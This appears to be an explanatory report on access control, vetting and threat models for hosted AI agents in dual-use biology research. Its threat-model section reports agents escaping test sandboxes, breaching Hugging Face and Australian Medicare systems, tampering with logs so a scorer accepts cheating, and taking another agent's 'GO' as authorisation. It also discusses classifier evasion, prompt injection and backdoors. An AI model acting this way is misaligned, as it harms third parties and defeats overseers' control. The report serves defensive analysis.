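# Access control and model protection for hosted AI agents in sensitive scientific research

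## What is a hosted scientific agent, and which parts of it need protection?

A hosted scientific agent is an AI system that plans research tasks and carries them out using tools. It runs on servers that its users reach over a network but do not control. Its core is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and commands for other software. The tools may be scientific databases, analysis programs or laboratory machines. Biologists and chemists use these agents to search the literature, design molecules, plan experiments and analyse results.

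Some of this work is dual-use, which means that people can use it for both good and harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A provider that refused every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would turn away people doing this kind of medicine, but answering them all would eventually help someone with worse intentions. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors deliberately make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Providers therefore often cannot tell from a request's wording whether to answer it, so they also want to know who is asking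 and to be sure that the system applying their rules is still the one they built.

### Services now in use

Early agents of this kind worked in chemistry. *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. ChemCrow gave a language model a set of chemistry tools and applied it to tasks such as synthesising paracetamol, while Coscientist added automated experiments and used them to optimise a palladium-catalysed reaction. An earlier version of the paper, *CRISPR-GPT* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), mentions that Coscientist ran on GPT-4. Because GPT-4 was hosted on OpenAI's servers, the chemists could protect their own software and instruments but not the model.

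OpenAI now has a model series for this market, GPT-Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes it as handling multi-step work such as reviewing literature, interpreting the function of biological sequences, planning experiments and analysing data, with a companion plugin that connects to more than 50 databases and tools. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested it on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what sequences do and around the 84th at generating new ones, but scoring the best of ten is generous, and the comparison rests on 57 past human results. Since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get GPT-Rosalind through a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users more capable models or fewer restrictions. In October,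 OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories.

Anthropic divides the work differently in Claude Science, which it released to ordinary paying subscribers in June 2026. The application runs on the laboratory's own laptop, server or cluster and sends the remote Claude model only the context that each step needs, so the agent is only partly hosted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a coordinating agent draws on over 60 skills and connectors and can start further agents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said Claude Science cut the time for some of his group's genetic analyses to about a tenth.

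### One request, from sign-in to stored record

A hypothetical university vaccine group (the "example laboratory") uses a fully hosted agent for protein design. One of its researchers wants a version of a viral surface protein that keeps its shape well enough to work in a vaccine.

She begins by signing in. Authentication confirms that whoever is connecting is the person or program they claim to be. It depends on a credential, which a person or program presents to prove identity or permission. Her credential is a passkey, a cryptographic key on her own device. The group's analysis scripts use an API key, a secret string that lets one program call another. After she signs in, her browser holds a token so that she does not have to sign in again for every request. Anyone who copies the token or the API key can act as the laboratory, and the service may not detect anything unusual at this point.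 An attacker who can change the account's details can get in without copying her passkey, for instance by registering a second one.

The next step is authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated person or program may do. The service looks up the user's access tier, a level of access with its own entry conditions, permissions and safeguards. For example, an account might be allowed to run the protein-design program but not to order DNA. Reading these permission records would show an attacker which accounts have the fewest restrictions. Write access would be more useful, because changing one line can raise an account's tier without a stolen password.

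The request now reaches the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The harness combines the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), the researcher's question, her uploaded files and a list of available tools into one long input. Anyone who intercepts this input could read the group's unpublished sequences and the provider's instructions, or alter what the model works from. An outsider can also alter the input without breaking into a server, by hiding instructions in a paper that the researcher uploads in good faith, an attack called prompt injection.

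From that input the model produces a plan and a series of tool commands. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the provider's controls. Copying is therefore the main worry, although someone who can alter the weights could also weaken the model's refusals or train in hidden behaviour. Distillation, which means training another model on this one's outputs, is a slower way to copy part of what it can do.

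The weights seem to be growing more valuable for protein design. OpenAI's paper *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models designed new protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and general coding tools, where scientists would normally use specialised biology models. Specialised models did help to supply sequences and pick candidates for the laboratory tests. If this result holds up, a provider can no longer remove the ability by taking the protein-design program off the tool list.

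A safety classifier is a smaller model that may check requests before the main model processes them, or check its outputs afterward, and flag those in a restricted category. When Anthropic's classifier flags a biology request to its model Fable 5, the system sends the request to the less capable Opus 5 instead of refusing it outright. The example laboratory would often have requests rerouted this way, since virology and molecular design are both on Anthropic's list of dual-use subjects. An attacker who could read the classifier's rules would have a better idea of how to phrase a request to avoid being flagged, and one who could edit the routing rule could get flagged requests to Fable 5 without rephrasing them.

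The harness then runs the commands. For this request that means a database search and a structure-prediction program, but some agents also direct physical equipment. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* describes a software standard from Anthropic that translates between Claude and microscopes, plate readers or robot arms. In a trial with Carnegie Mellon University, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 judged its first result too poor, adjusted its approach and ran a second experiment, reportedly without human intervention. In Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, says the work is in the "very early innings" and human oversight remains essential. The harness holds credentials for each of these tools, and a thief who copies them can reach the database or the instrument without going through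 the agent. Altered commands or results may be harder to catch; for example, a swapped file could spoil an experiment that the group only runs weeks later.

Last, the service stores a record of the request, the answer and the tool calls. The laboratory needs this record to reproduce the work, and the provider needs it to investigate misuse. But it also gathers the laboratory's unpublished ideas in one place, where an intruder could steal them, and an intruder who can edit the record can remove evidence of the intrusion. Providers are still working out who should hold such records. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a plan for storage that only the customer controls. Until that is available, the company lets eligible customers use the model with zero data retention, which leaves less to steal but also less to examine if someone is later found to have used a credential without authorization.

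### Secrecy, integrity and limits on use

That sequence involves three aims. The weights, the credentials and the laboratory's unpublished sequences have to stay secret. The weights, the permission records and the stored log have to stay unaltered, which security engineers call integrity. The provider also wants to limit what people do with the system, even when nobody has stolen or changed it. A defence that serves one aim can be useless for another. For example, encrypting the weights does not stop an administrator from raising a friend's access tier. Similarly, a researcher with a valid passkey can ask for help with a toxin unrelated to her project without revealing a secret or altering a file.

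An agent's configuration deserves similar attention to its weights, although public discussion tends to centre on weight theft. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour: the system prompt, tool list, permissions, safeguard settings and routing rules. OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026 illustrates how much it can matter. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no added training data or tuning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical document for the release. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Scored on the most frequent answer from 32 attempts, with no credit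 for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra got 63.3%.

These are the company's own figures, and a knowledge test is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out an attack. But because the weights are identical, the gap must come from the configuration. An intruder who could apply Rosalind's settings to an ordinary Astra account would have the more permissive biology model without copying the weights.

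### What hosting lets a provider do

All of these controls depend on the provider running the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, points out that managed access both reduces the chance of illegitimate use and provides a foundation for overseeing how people use the tools. A provider can refuse a request, watch for patterns of misuse, update its safeguards and revoke access.

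Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 has involved all of these. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and, in August 2026, released the new version to all users at once, with nothing for them to install. In Anthropic's own testing, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company also changed the model that receives flagged requests. This was Opus 4.8 at launch, according to a June report by the health-industry news outlet HLTH (2026), and Opus 5 by August. Anthropic also monitors how its models are used. Engadget writes that, by the company's own recent account, it had flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons.

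According to a July report by HLTH (2026), users lost access early on to both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, under US export controls after Amazon researchers described ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic restored access after working with Amazon and the authorities on the problem. Nobody can revoke access in this way once a model's weights are public. A downloaded copy has no sign-in page, the person running it can leave out the classifier, and the developer's later decisions don't affect it.

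Hosting makes control possible, but the Amazon findings suggest that it does not make that control reliable. Hosting also has drawbacks for legitimate users. As of August, Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research, and a laboratory that builds its work around a hosted model can lose access to it halfway through a project.

The provider's control is also limited to its own servers. Anthropic designed Claude Science to ask before it uses new computing resources, which helps a researcher supervise the agent. But that part of the software runs on the laboratory's machine, where a determined user could tamper with it. Any check that must work even when the user tries to bypass it should therefore run on the provider's servers.

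### Sign-in and tampering in CRISPR-GPT

These questions also arise outside the large companies. CRISPR-GPT is an academic agent for gene editing with CRISPR, a family of techniques for cutting or changing DNA at a chosen site. People use it through a web interface, and it covers 22 tasks, from choosing an editing system to analysing the sequencing data. Qu and colleagues gave it to two junior researchers with no experience of gene editing, and both succeeded at the first attempt. One switched off four genes in lung cancer cells with roughly 80% efficiency. The other activated two genes in melanoma cells, with efficiencies of 56.5% and 90.2%. No comparison group worked without the agent, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to their success. Access to the agent matters because the developers set out to help beginners do skilled laboratory work.

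The safeguards mostly check the content of a request. Users must specify which organism they are editing. For human tissue, the agent shows a warning, links to an international moratorium on heritable genome editing and asks the user to confirm having read it. A request involving human germline cells or dangerous viruses produces an error and stops the work. The virus check seems to be a later addition, because the safety section that Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 covers only heritable editing and genetic privacy. To protect patients' privacy, another filter detects DNA or RNA sequences of 20 or more bases and asks the user to delete them before the prompt goes to an outside model. None of these checks verifies who the user is, and anyone can click to confirm, whether or not they have read the moratorium.

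The main text of *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (2025) does not discuss how users authenticate. One sentence in the supplement recommends security measures "such as the authentication mechanism we are using" to keep the underlying agent from being attacked, bypassed or modified. The accompanying safety note does not describe the mechanism or report a test of it. The developers did test the content checks, by submitting a set of worrying requests and examining what the agent did.

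That sentence also relies heavily on authentication. A sign-in check can keep strangers out, but it will not detect when someone with legitimate server access edits the keyword list or a prompt. Responsibility for protecting the agent is split between OpenAI and the group. The agent's main components run on GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI holds. The group is responsible for the prompts, the filters and a small additional model it trained on scientists' forum discussions, so securing OpenAI's weights does not protect CRISPR-GPT's virus check.

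## Who could misuse or attack such an agent, and through which openings?

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and which attacks are out of scope. The example laboratory needs one to match its defences to particular attackers. The laboratory must protect its unpublished sequences, access tier and instruments, while the provider must protect the weights and configuration. Stealing virus samples from the laboratory's freezer and running a downloaded model at home are out of scope here because no control on the hosted service would affect them.

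How much an attacker gains from the agent depends partly on skill. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. On computer-based biology tasks, however, a 2026 study found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The reviewers warn against comparing such estimates directly, but the two results suggest that a protein-design agent would help a novice attacker more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. The importance of hands-on skill is disputed, and the reviewers also cite an analysis arguing that specialists overstate it.

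### Impostors, account thieves and approved researchers

An impostor applicant may use a false or borrowed identity, perhaps claiming to belong to the example laboratory, to get a tier that the provider reserves for real researchers. A successful impostor gains access to the more permissive model but not to the laboratory's files. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* names terrorist groups, lone attackers and states as possible misusers of AI in biology. Several specialists pointed the newspaper to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose 1995 sarin attack on Tokyo's rail lines killed 13 people. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone attacker mainly gains information and troubleshooting help, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. A group could also put forward a member with real qualifications, and a check of that person's documents would find nothing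 false.

A thief who takes over a real researcher's account may want the same permissive model or the group's unpublished work. The thief avoids vetting (the provider's check of an applicant's identity, institution and purpose) because the account has already passed it. A copied token or API key is enough to get in, as is control of the email address used to reset the account. The thief can then access everything the researcher can, including stored conversations and any instrument her agent has permission to run. The provider will probably question the victim first, because the laboratory's name is on the account.

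An approved researcher with bad intent can misuse the agent through a valid account and a plausible project, without stealing or faking anything. They might want to make a weapon or, more mundanely, sell the group's designs to a competitor. Their access exposes colleagues' files and the laboratory's reagents and equipment as well as the model. Chan and colleagues rate AI protein design as a moderate risk on its own, but a higher one when combined with DNA synthesis, an insider or an agent that can run experiments. A vaccine group could have all of these in one building. Chan and colleagues also expect AI to give experts in the relevant field speed and breadth rather than basic competence, so such a researcher may be dangerous even without the agent, though it could still shorten their work.

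### Provider staff, suppliers and states

A provider employee might abuse their administrative permissions for money, out of a grievance, as a favour or under pressure from a government. Depending on the job, those permissions could give access to the records of who has which tier, the rule that routes flagged requests, the stored logs or the model weights. If an employee changes a tier and then edits the log, the laboratory has almost no way of noticing, so it has to rely on how the provider divides permissions among its staff.

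Suppliers include cloud companies, testing firms and developers of software packages. Someone who compromises a supplier wants whatever that supplier can reach, and gets there through a connection the provider set up on purpose. This may already have happened to Anthropic. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported in April that the company was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had given the model, which is strong at cybersecurity, only to a small group of partners. *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that a few members of a private online forum had access from the day of the announcement and used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The account came from one unnamed person,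 who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. If the account is right, the group got around Anthropic's limits on who could use the model by going through a vendor.

Software suppliers create a less visible risk. Chan and colleagues warn that compromised updates, weights or software dependencies can introduce backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. A package inside the harness runs with the harness's permissions, and researchers using the service would have no reason to know it was there.

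A state can use all of these means together. It can recruit an employee, compromise a supplier and wait for years. RAND, a US think tank, ranks operations by the most capable states as its highest attacker class. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain relatively little from a model because their own programmes are already strong, although a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with a state's specialist staff and advanced infrastructure. States are therefore probably more interested in the weights and the laboratory's unpublished designs than in a researcher's access tier. The example laboratory cannot keep out a determined state and can reasonably leave most of that job to the provider in its threat model, but it can still limit what it uploads.

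### Agents that exceed their task

The agent itself also belongs on the list, because it already has the credentials, tools and network connection that an outsider would have to steal. Including it doesn't require believing that AI systems have motives. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests "a mind or motive of its own". In a threat model, the agent's aim is to finish its task, its means are its permissions and any flaws it finds, and the assets it reaches can include third parties' systems. Agents under development at OpenAI and Anthropic reached such systems in 2026.

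OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July. The test measured how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal server for installing software packages, and that server could reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in it to get online and to leave each other messages. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. Over the following days, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They were trying to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% came from a set of 198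 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The isolation had failed, and OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the messages mattered. They rebuilt the package server and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were back online.

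OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could be more than 100 times lower when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Both results are encouraging for customers, but they are the company's own reconstructions, and it improved the monitors for its investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

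METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days spent at OpenAI's premises by two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes and reports that some tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. A provider that relies on logs to reconstruct what an agent did therefore has to keep them where the agent cannot alter them.

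One exchange in OpenAI's account is directly relevant to laboratories that use several agents at once. An agent wrote in its reasoning that running its code on Hugging Face would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A harness that accepts approval only from a named person, through a channel that agents cannot write to, would have rejected that message.

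OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, affecting three organisations. The earliest of the six dated from April. Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. In fact, the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, so Claude could reach real systems without having to escape that environment.

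The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. It continued after its reasoning had identified the system as real. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials Mythos 5 then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

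Anthropic says that it and its partner could have checked the network connections beforehand, watched the runs live or read the transcripts more thoroughly. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally apply to customers' requests. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. That seems a fair description of the open connection, but it fits less well when a model recognised a real company and continued.

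**Medicare.** In June, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models then accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The most serious case involved the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an old system that researchers and academics typically use for aggregated data. When the portal refused the agent certain information, the agent found another way in. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

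OpenAI had intended the model to work from published statistics, but it ran the model without the full safeguards of its public products, and no other control restricted the agent to public sources. Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would examine why.

OpenAI was then slow to report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement contradicts this. Anyone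 whose credentials were on that server needed to know so they could change them.

These incidents are weak evidence about how often a paying laboratory's agent would do something similar, because none of the systems was a scientific service and none of the agents had the full safeguards that their makers apply for customers. Chan and colleagues note that no incident has yet demonstrated this type of failure in an agent connected to a wet laboratory. But the Medicare case is uncomfortably close to ordinary research, including the daily work of the example laboratory's agent. In the other tests, the model's task was to attack something, whereas this agent had a factual question to answer and a database of the sort that a health researcher might use.

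The public record may also be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that in an earlier incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published a story about it.

### Openings and the controls on them

The table below matches each opening with the control meant to close it. Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, and only while it needs them. A signed manifest is a list of approved files and settings with their cryptographic fingerprints, signed so that anyone can detect a change. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software and settings a machine is running.

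| Opening | What is at stake | Control meant to close it | What that control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application for a higher tier | The more permissive model | Vetting of identity, institution and purpose | A real researcher who hides a harmful purpose, or forms one later |
| Sign-in, tokens and API keys | Everything the account can reach | Passkeys, short-lived tokens, quick replacement of leaked keys | Account recovery, and tokens that a thief copies after sign-in |
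| A valid account in its owner's hands | Dual-use help, colleagues' files | Safety classifiers, monitoring, separate permissions for each project | Harmful requests that resemble the approved project |
| Administrative access at the provider | Tiers, routing rules, logs, weights | Least privilege, approval by a second person, logs that staff cannot edit | Staff who collude, and permissions kept for emergencies |
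| Vendors' environments | Restricted models, customers' data | Narrow vendor accounts that expire | Misuse by a vendor's own staff within those limits |
| Software packages and updates | The harness and configuration | Signed manifests, attestation | Harmful code that was in a package before the provider signed it |
| Stored weights | A working copy of the model | Encryption, limits on copying | Distillation through ordinary requests, and theft while the weights are in use |
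| Papers, files and tool results that the agent reads | The direction of the agent's actions | Filters for prompt injection, limits on tools | Hidden instructions that need only the tools the agent already has |
| The agent's tools and network connection | Instruments, databases, strangers' systems | Sandboxes, least privilege, human approval | Unknown flaws in permitted services, and people who approve without reading |
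| The provider's test environments | Strangers' systems, the provider's own network | The isolation and monitoring that protect the public service | Tests that have to run without some safeguards in order to measure a model's abilities |

Many of these controls stop actions outside someone's permissions but miss harmful actions within them. Logs can help catch those harmful actions, although Chan and colleagues point out that logs are only as useful as the processes that examine them. They also find that cloud companies verify customers inconsistently, laboratories have weak controls on agents that run experiments, and regulators have no binding system for verifying access to models.

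So the example laboratory has to do part of the work. It knows before the provider does that a student has left the group, and it decides whether its agent may start an instrument without asking first. If the laboratory doesn't report the departure, an account that the provider vetted correctly stays open to someone who no longer has a reason to use it.

### Does access control matter most?

Chan and colleagues call access control "the most consequential of these layers" because it determines whether a provider can enforce the later safeguards. Once the weights are public, the provider can no longer monitor use, screen outputs or revoke access. Access control matters even more for models that work directly on DNA or protein sequences. These models have no representation of a user's intentions and cannot refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the controls around them.

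This is a good argument for hosting, but the review uses "access control" to mean both keeping the weights private and deciding whom to admit. It describes the decisive property as "architectural rather than procedural", and its reasoning gives much less support to the idea that vetting prevents most misuse. A control that does little to stop a particular attacker can still be necessary for other safeguards to work.

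Suppose a member of the example laboratory decides to misuse the agent. Vetting has confirmed her identity, her university affiliation and her vaccine project. Her passkey is genuine, and her tier allows work on viral proteins. The agent may also refuse fewer requests from users in her tier, as GPT-Rosalind-6 does, in which case approval has removed some of the safeguards an anonymous user would face. Hosting still helps because the provider has a record under her name, can look for changes in her requests and can close her account, but her harmful requests may look much like her colleagues' ordinary ones.

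Chan and colleagues recognise insiders as a distinct problem, writing that they bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model less effective. That description fits a provider's administrator better than this researcher. She passes verification honestly and leaves a complete log, so the difficulty is recognising misuse in it.

The language model may not catch what vetting missed, even though it can refuse requests when a protein model cannot. The review cites SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were. The harness around a model can also provide help that the model would restrict on its own.

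The reviewers argue that no single layer of protection, including access control, is enough. For agents, they recommend least privilege, sandboxed tools, human authorisation before safety-critical actions and comprehensive logs. These measures probably protect against an approved insider better than a stricter application form would. If a second member of the group has to approve every DNA order, a dishonest researcher needs an accomplice or a convincing explanation. The approver also has to review related orders together, because short fragments may not look suspicious one at a time.

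Much the same applies to an agent that exceeds its task, which is also an insider with valid permissions. Better vetting of users would not have prevented any of the 2026 incidents, because the companies themselves had set the agents' tasks.

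## How do providers decide which researchers get access?

Vetting is most clearly useful against applicants who pretend to be someone else. It also gives the provider a named person and institution to question if an approved account later causes trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes for the life sciences, and both have changed who is eligible more than once in 2026.

Approved researchers get different things from each company. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind as a separate product, whereas Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and vetted users can get Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards for biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much an unapproved researcher misses. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored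 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so scientists in most fields probably lose very little by using Fable.

The example laboratory would notice the difference more, because it designs viral proteins. Anthropic had two outside organisations test protein binders (molecules that attach to a chosen target) designed by the earlier Mythos 5.1. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. The targets included a surface protein of the Nipah virus. A vaccine group might well want help with such work, but Fable passes it to a less capable model.

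### From application to approval

At OpenAI, an organisation applies on behalf of its researchers. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is also a contract. It covers OpenAI's main models, and OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. The person who submits the form has to show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that they have the authority to apply for it. A postdoc at the example laboratory would probably have to find someone who can sign for the university.

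These checks are better at stopping impostors when the evidence comes from a source the applicant does not control. An applicant can forge a letter on university paper, so a provider gets stronger evidence by finding the department's telephone number itself and calling.

OpenAI also wants a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A vaccine group asking about viral surface proteins fits easily, but a marketing agency would need to justify the same request. After approval, the customer may use the programme only for the activities it described. The permitted categories are broad and include vaccine development, genomics, supervised teaching and life-sciences "diligence", which presumably means investors examining a biotechnology company before investing. If the example laboratory gets approval for vaccine design and then starts a project on toxins, it has to tell OpenAI, even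 if the new project is harmless.

Anyone can write a statement of purpose, though, and a truthful one can still describe worrying work. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning features. The people in the five detailed cases were working scientists, and the company could not be certain whether they intended harm. One case involved a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities) on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. A funded grant is about the best evidence of a legitimate purpose that most scientists could show a vetting team. The statement of purpose may therefore be more useful after the provider grants access, when it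 can compare the account's requests with the statement.

The evidence of oversight in OpenAI's biology terms mostly concerns staff. An organisation ticks a box to warrant that it has a misconduct policy with ways to report problems, basic controls on insider risk, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The insider controls might include regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, so that no privileged employee can complete a sensitive step alone. A tick is weak evidence that any of this happens, but false information on the form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can ask for documents before approval or at any time during the access period.

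OpenAI gives more explicit attention to biological safety in two other programmes. It weighs biosafety and security controls, among other factors, when deciding who can join its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Applicants to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* write short answers about responsible use, biosecurity and access controls. Each answer can run to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words, which leaves applicants little room to show that a biosafety committee they describe does its job.

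The decision itself is the part of the process that applicants see least. OpenAI reviews Biodefense proposals as they arrive and contacts the applicants who qualify. It says it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on the ones it rejects, but teams can revise and resubmit. A rejected laboratory therefore has to guess whether the problem was its science, its paperwork or something else. Providers have a security reason to say little, because a detailed explanation would also show an impostor which part of the story to improve. But telling an applicant that the provider could not confirm her affiliation would reveal almost nothing, and an honest applicant could fix the problem.

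### Renewal and revocation

Approval goes out of date as students leave, projects end and new managers drop their predecessors' precautions. OpenAI deals with this in its biology terms by requiring customers to report any material change to what they submitted, but the terms set no fixed renewal date.

Press coverage has described a stricter renewal schedule for Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. A standard grant would need renewal every year, while a high-risk grant would cover one project and need renewal every six months. Anthropic mentions neither kind of grant in its product information for Mythos 5.2, so these terms are best treated as unconfirmed.

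If the terms are accurate, they have an advantage over a duty to report changes, because renewal comes due even if nobody remembers to report one. Suppose the example laboratory forgets to mention that a student has left. With yearly renewal, the mistake lasts a year at most, provided that someone checks the list of users instead of copying it from the previous form. Renewing every six months would halve that maximum, but the extra paperwork would burden a small group more than a drug company.

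OpenAI can suspend or end access whenever it considers this necessary for safety or security, and it owes no refund. It can also let a customer continue under extra conditions. Customers must report any suspected unauthorised access or misuse within 24 hours. This is a demanding deadline for a university, and OpenAI itself took weeks to report the Medicare breach.

The contract also moves some of the financial risk to the customer. If someone uses the laboratory's approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the university must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body legally barred from making such a promise. This gives the university a reason to take its responsibility for users seriously, but it may also persuade the university's lawyers not to sign.

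### How the companies' programmes differ

To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit. OpenAI also requires it to have strong governance and safety oversight to prevent misuse, and to restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

Clear public benefit is harder to show than a purpose that fits the institution's mission. A cosmetics company studying skin cells could easily meet the mission test but struggle to show much public benefit. The stricter entry rules make sense for a more permissive model.

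In May 2026, OpenAI added a way for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind for free on projects such as outbreak modelling, early detection and DNA screening (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that helps companies recognise dangerous DNA orders. At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefense missions.

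Defensive work can be dual-use. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen mutant enzymes, partly for medicines and partly to characterise emerging biological threats. OpenAI gives priority to Biodefense applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results. Sharing makes sense for an outbreak model, but a company that published everything it learned about which dangerous DNA orders escape detection would also help attackers. Applicants' biosecurity answers are a chance to settle what should be shared before the work begins.

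OpenAI's Special Access Program is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application through their account representative. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI links the program to the safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, which in July 2025 became the first model it treated as highly capable in biology.

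Anthropic's plans have become more cautious. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* described a plan to give select researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. By the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic was offering safeguards designed for professional research and development, while keeping all its other safeguards. That seems the better design, since a group that makes vaccines doesn't need a model that will answer anything about biology.

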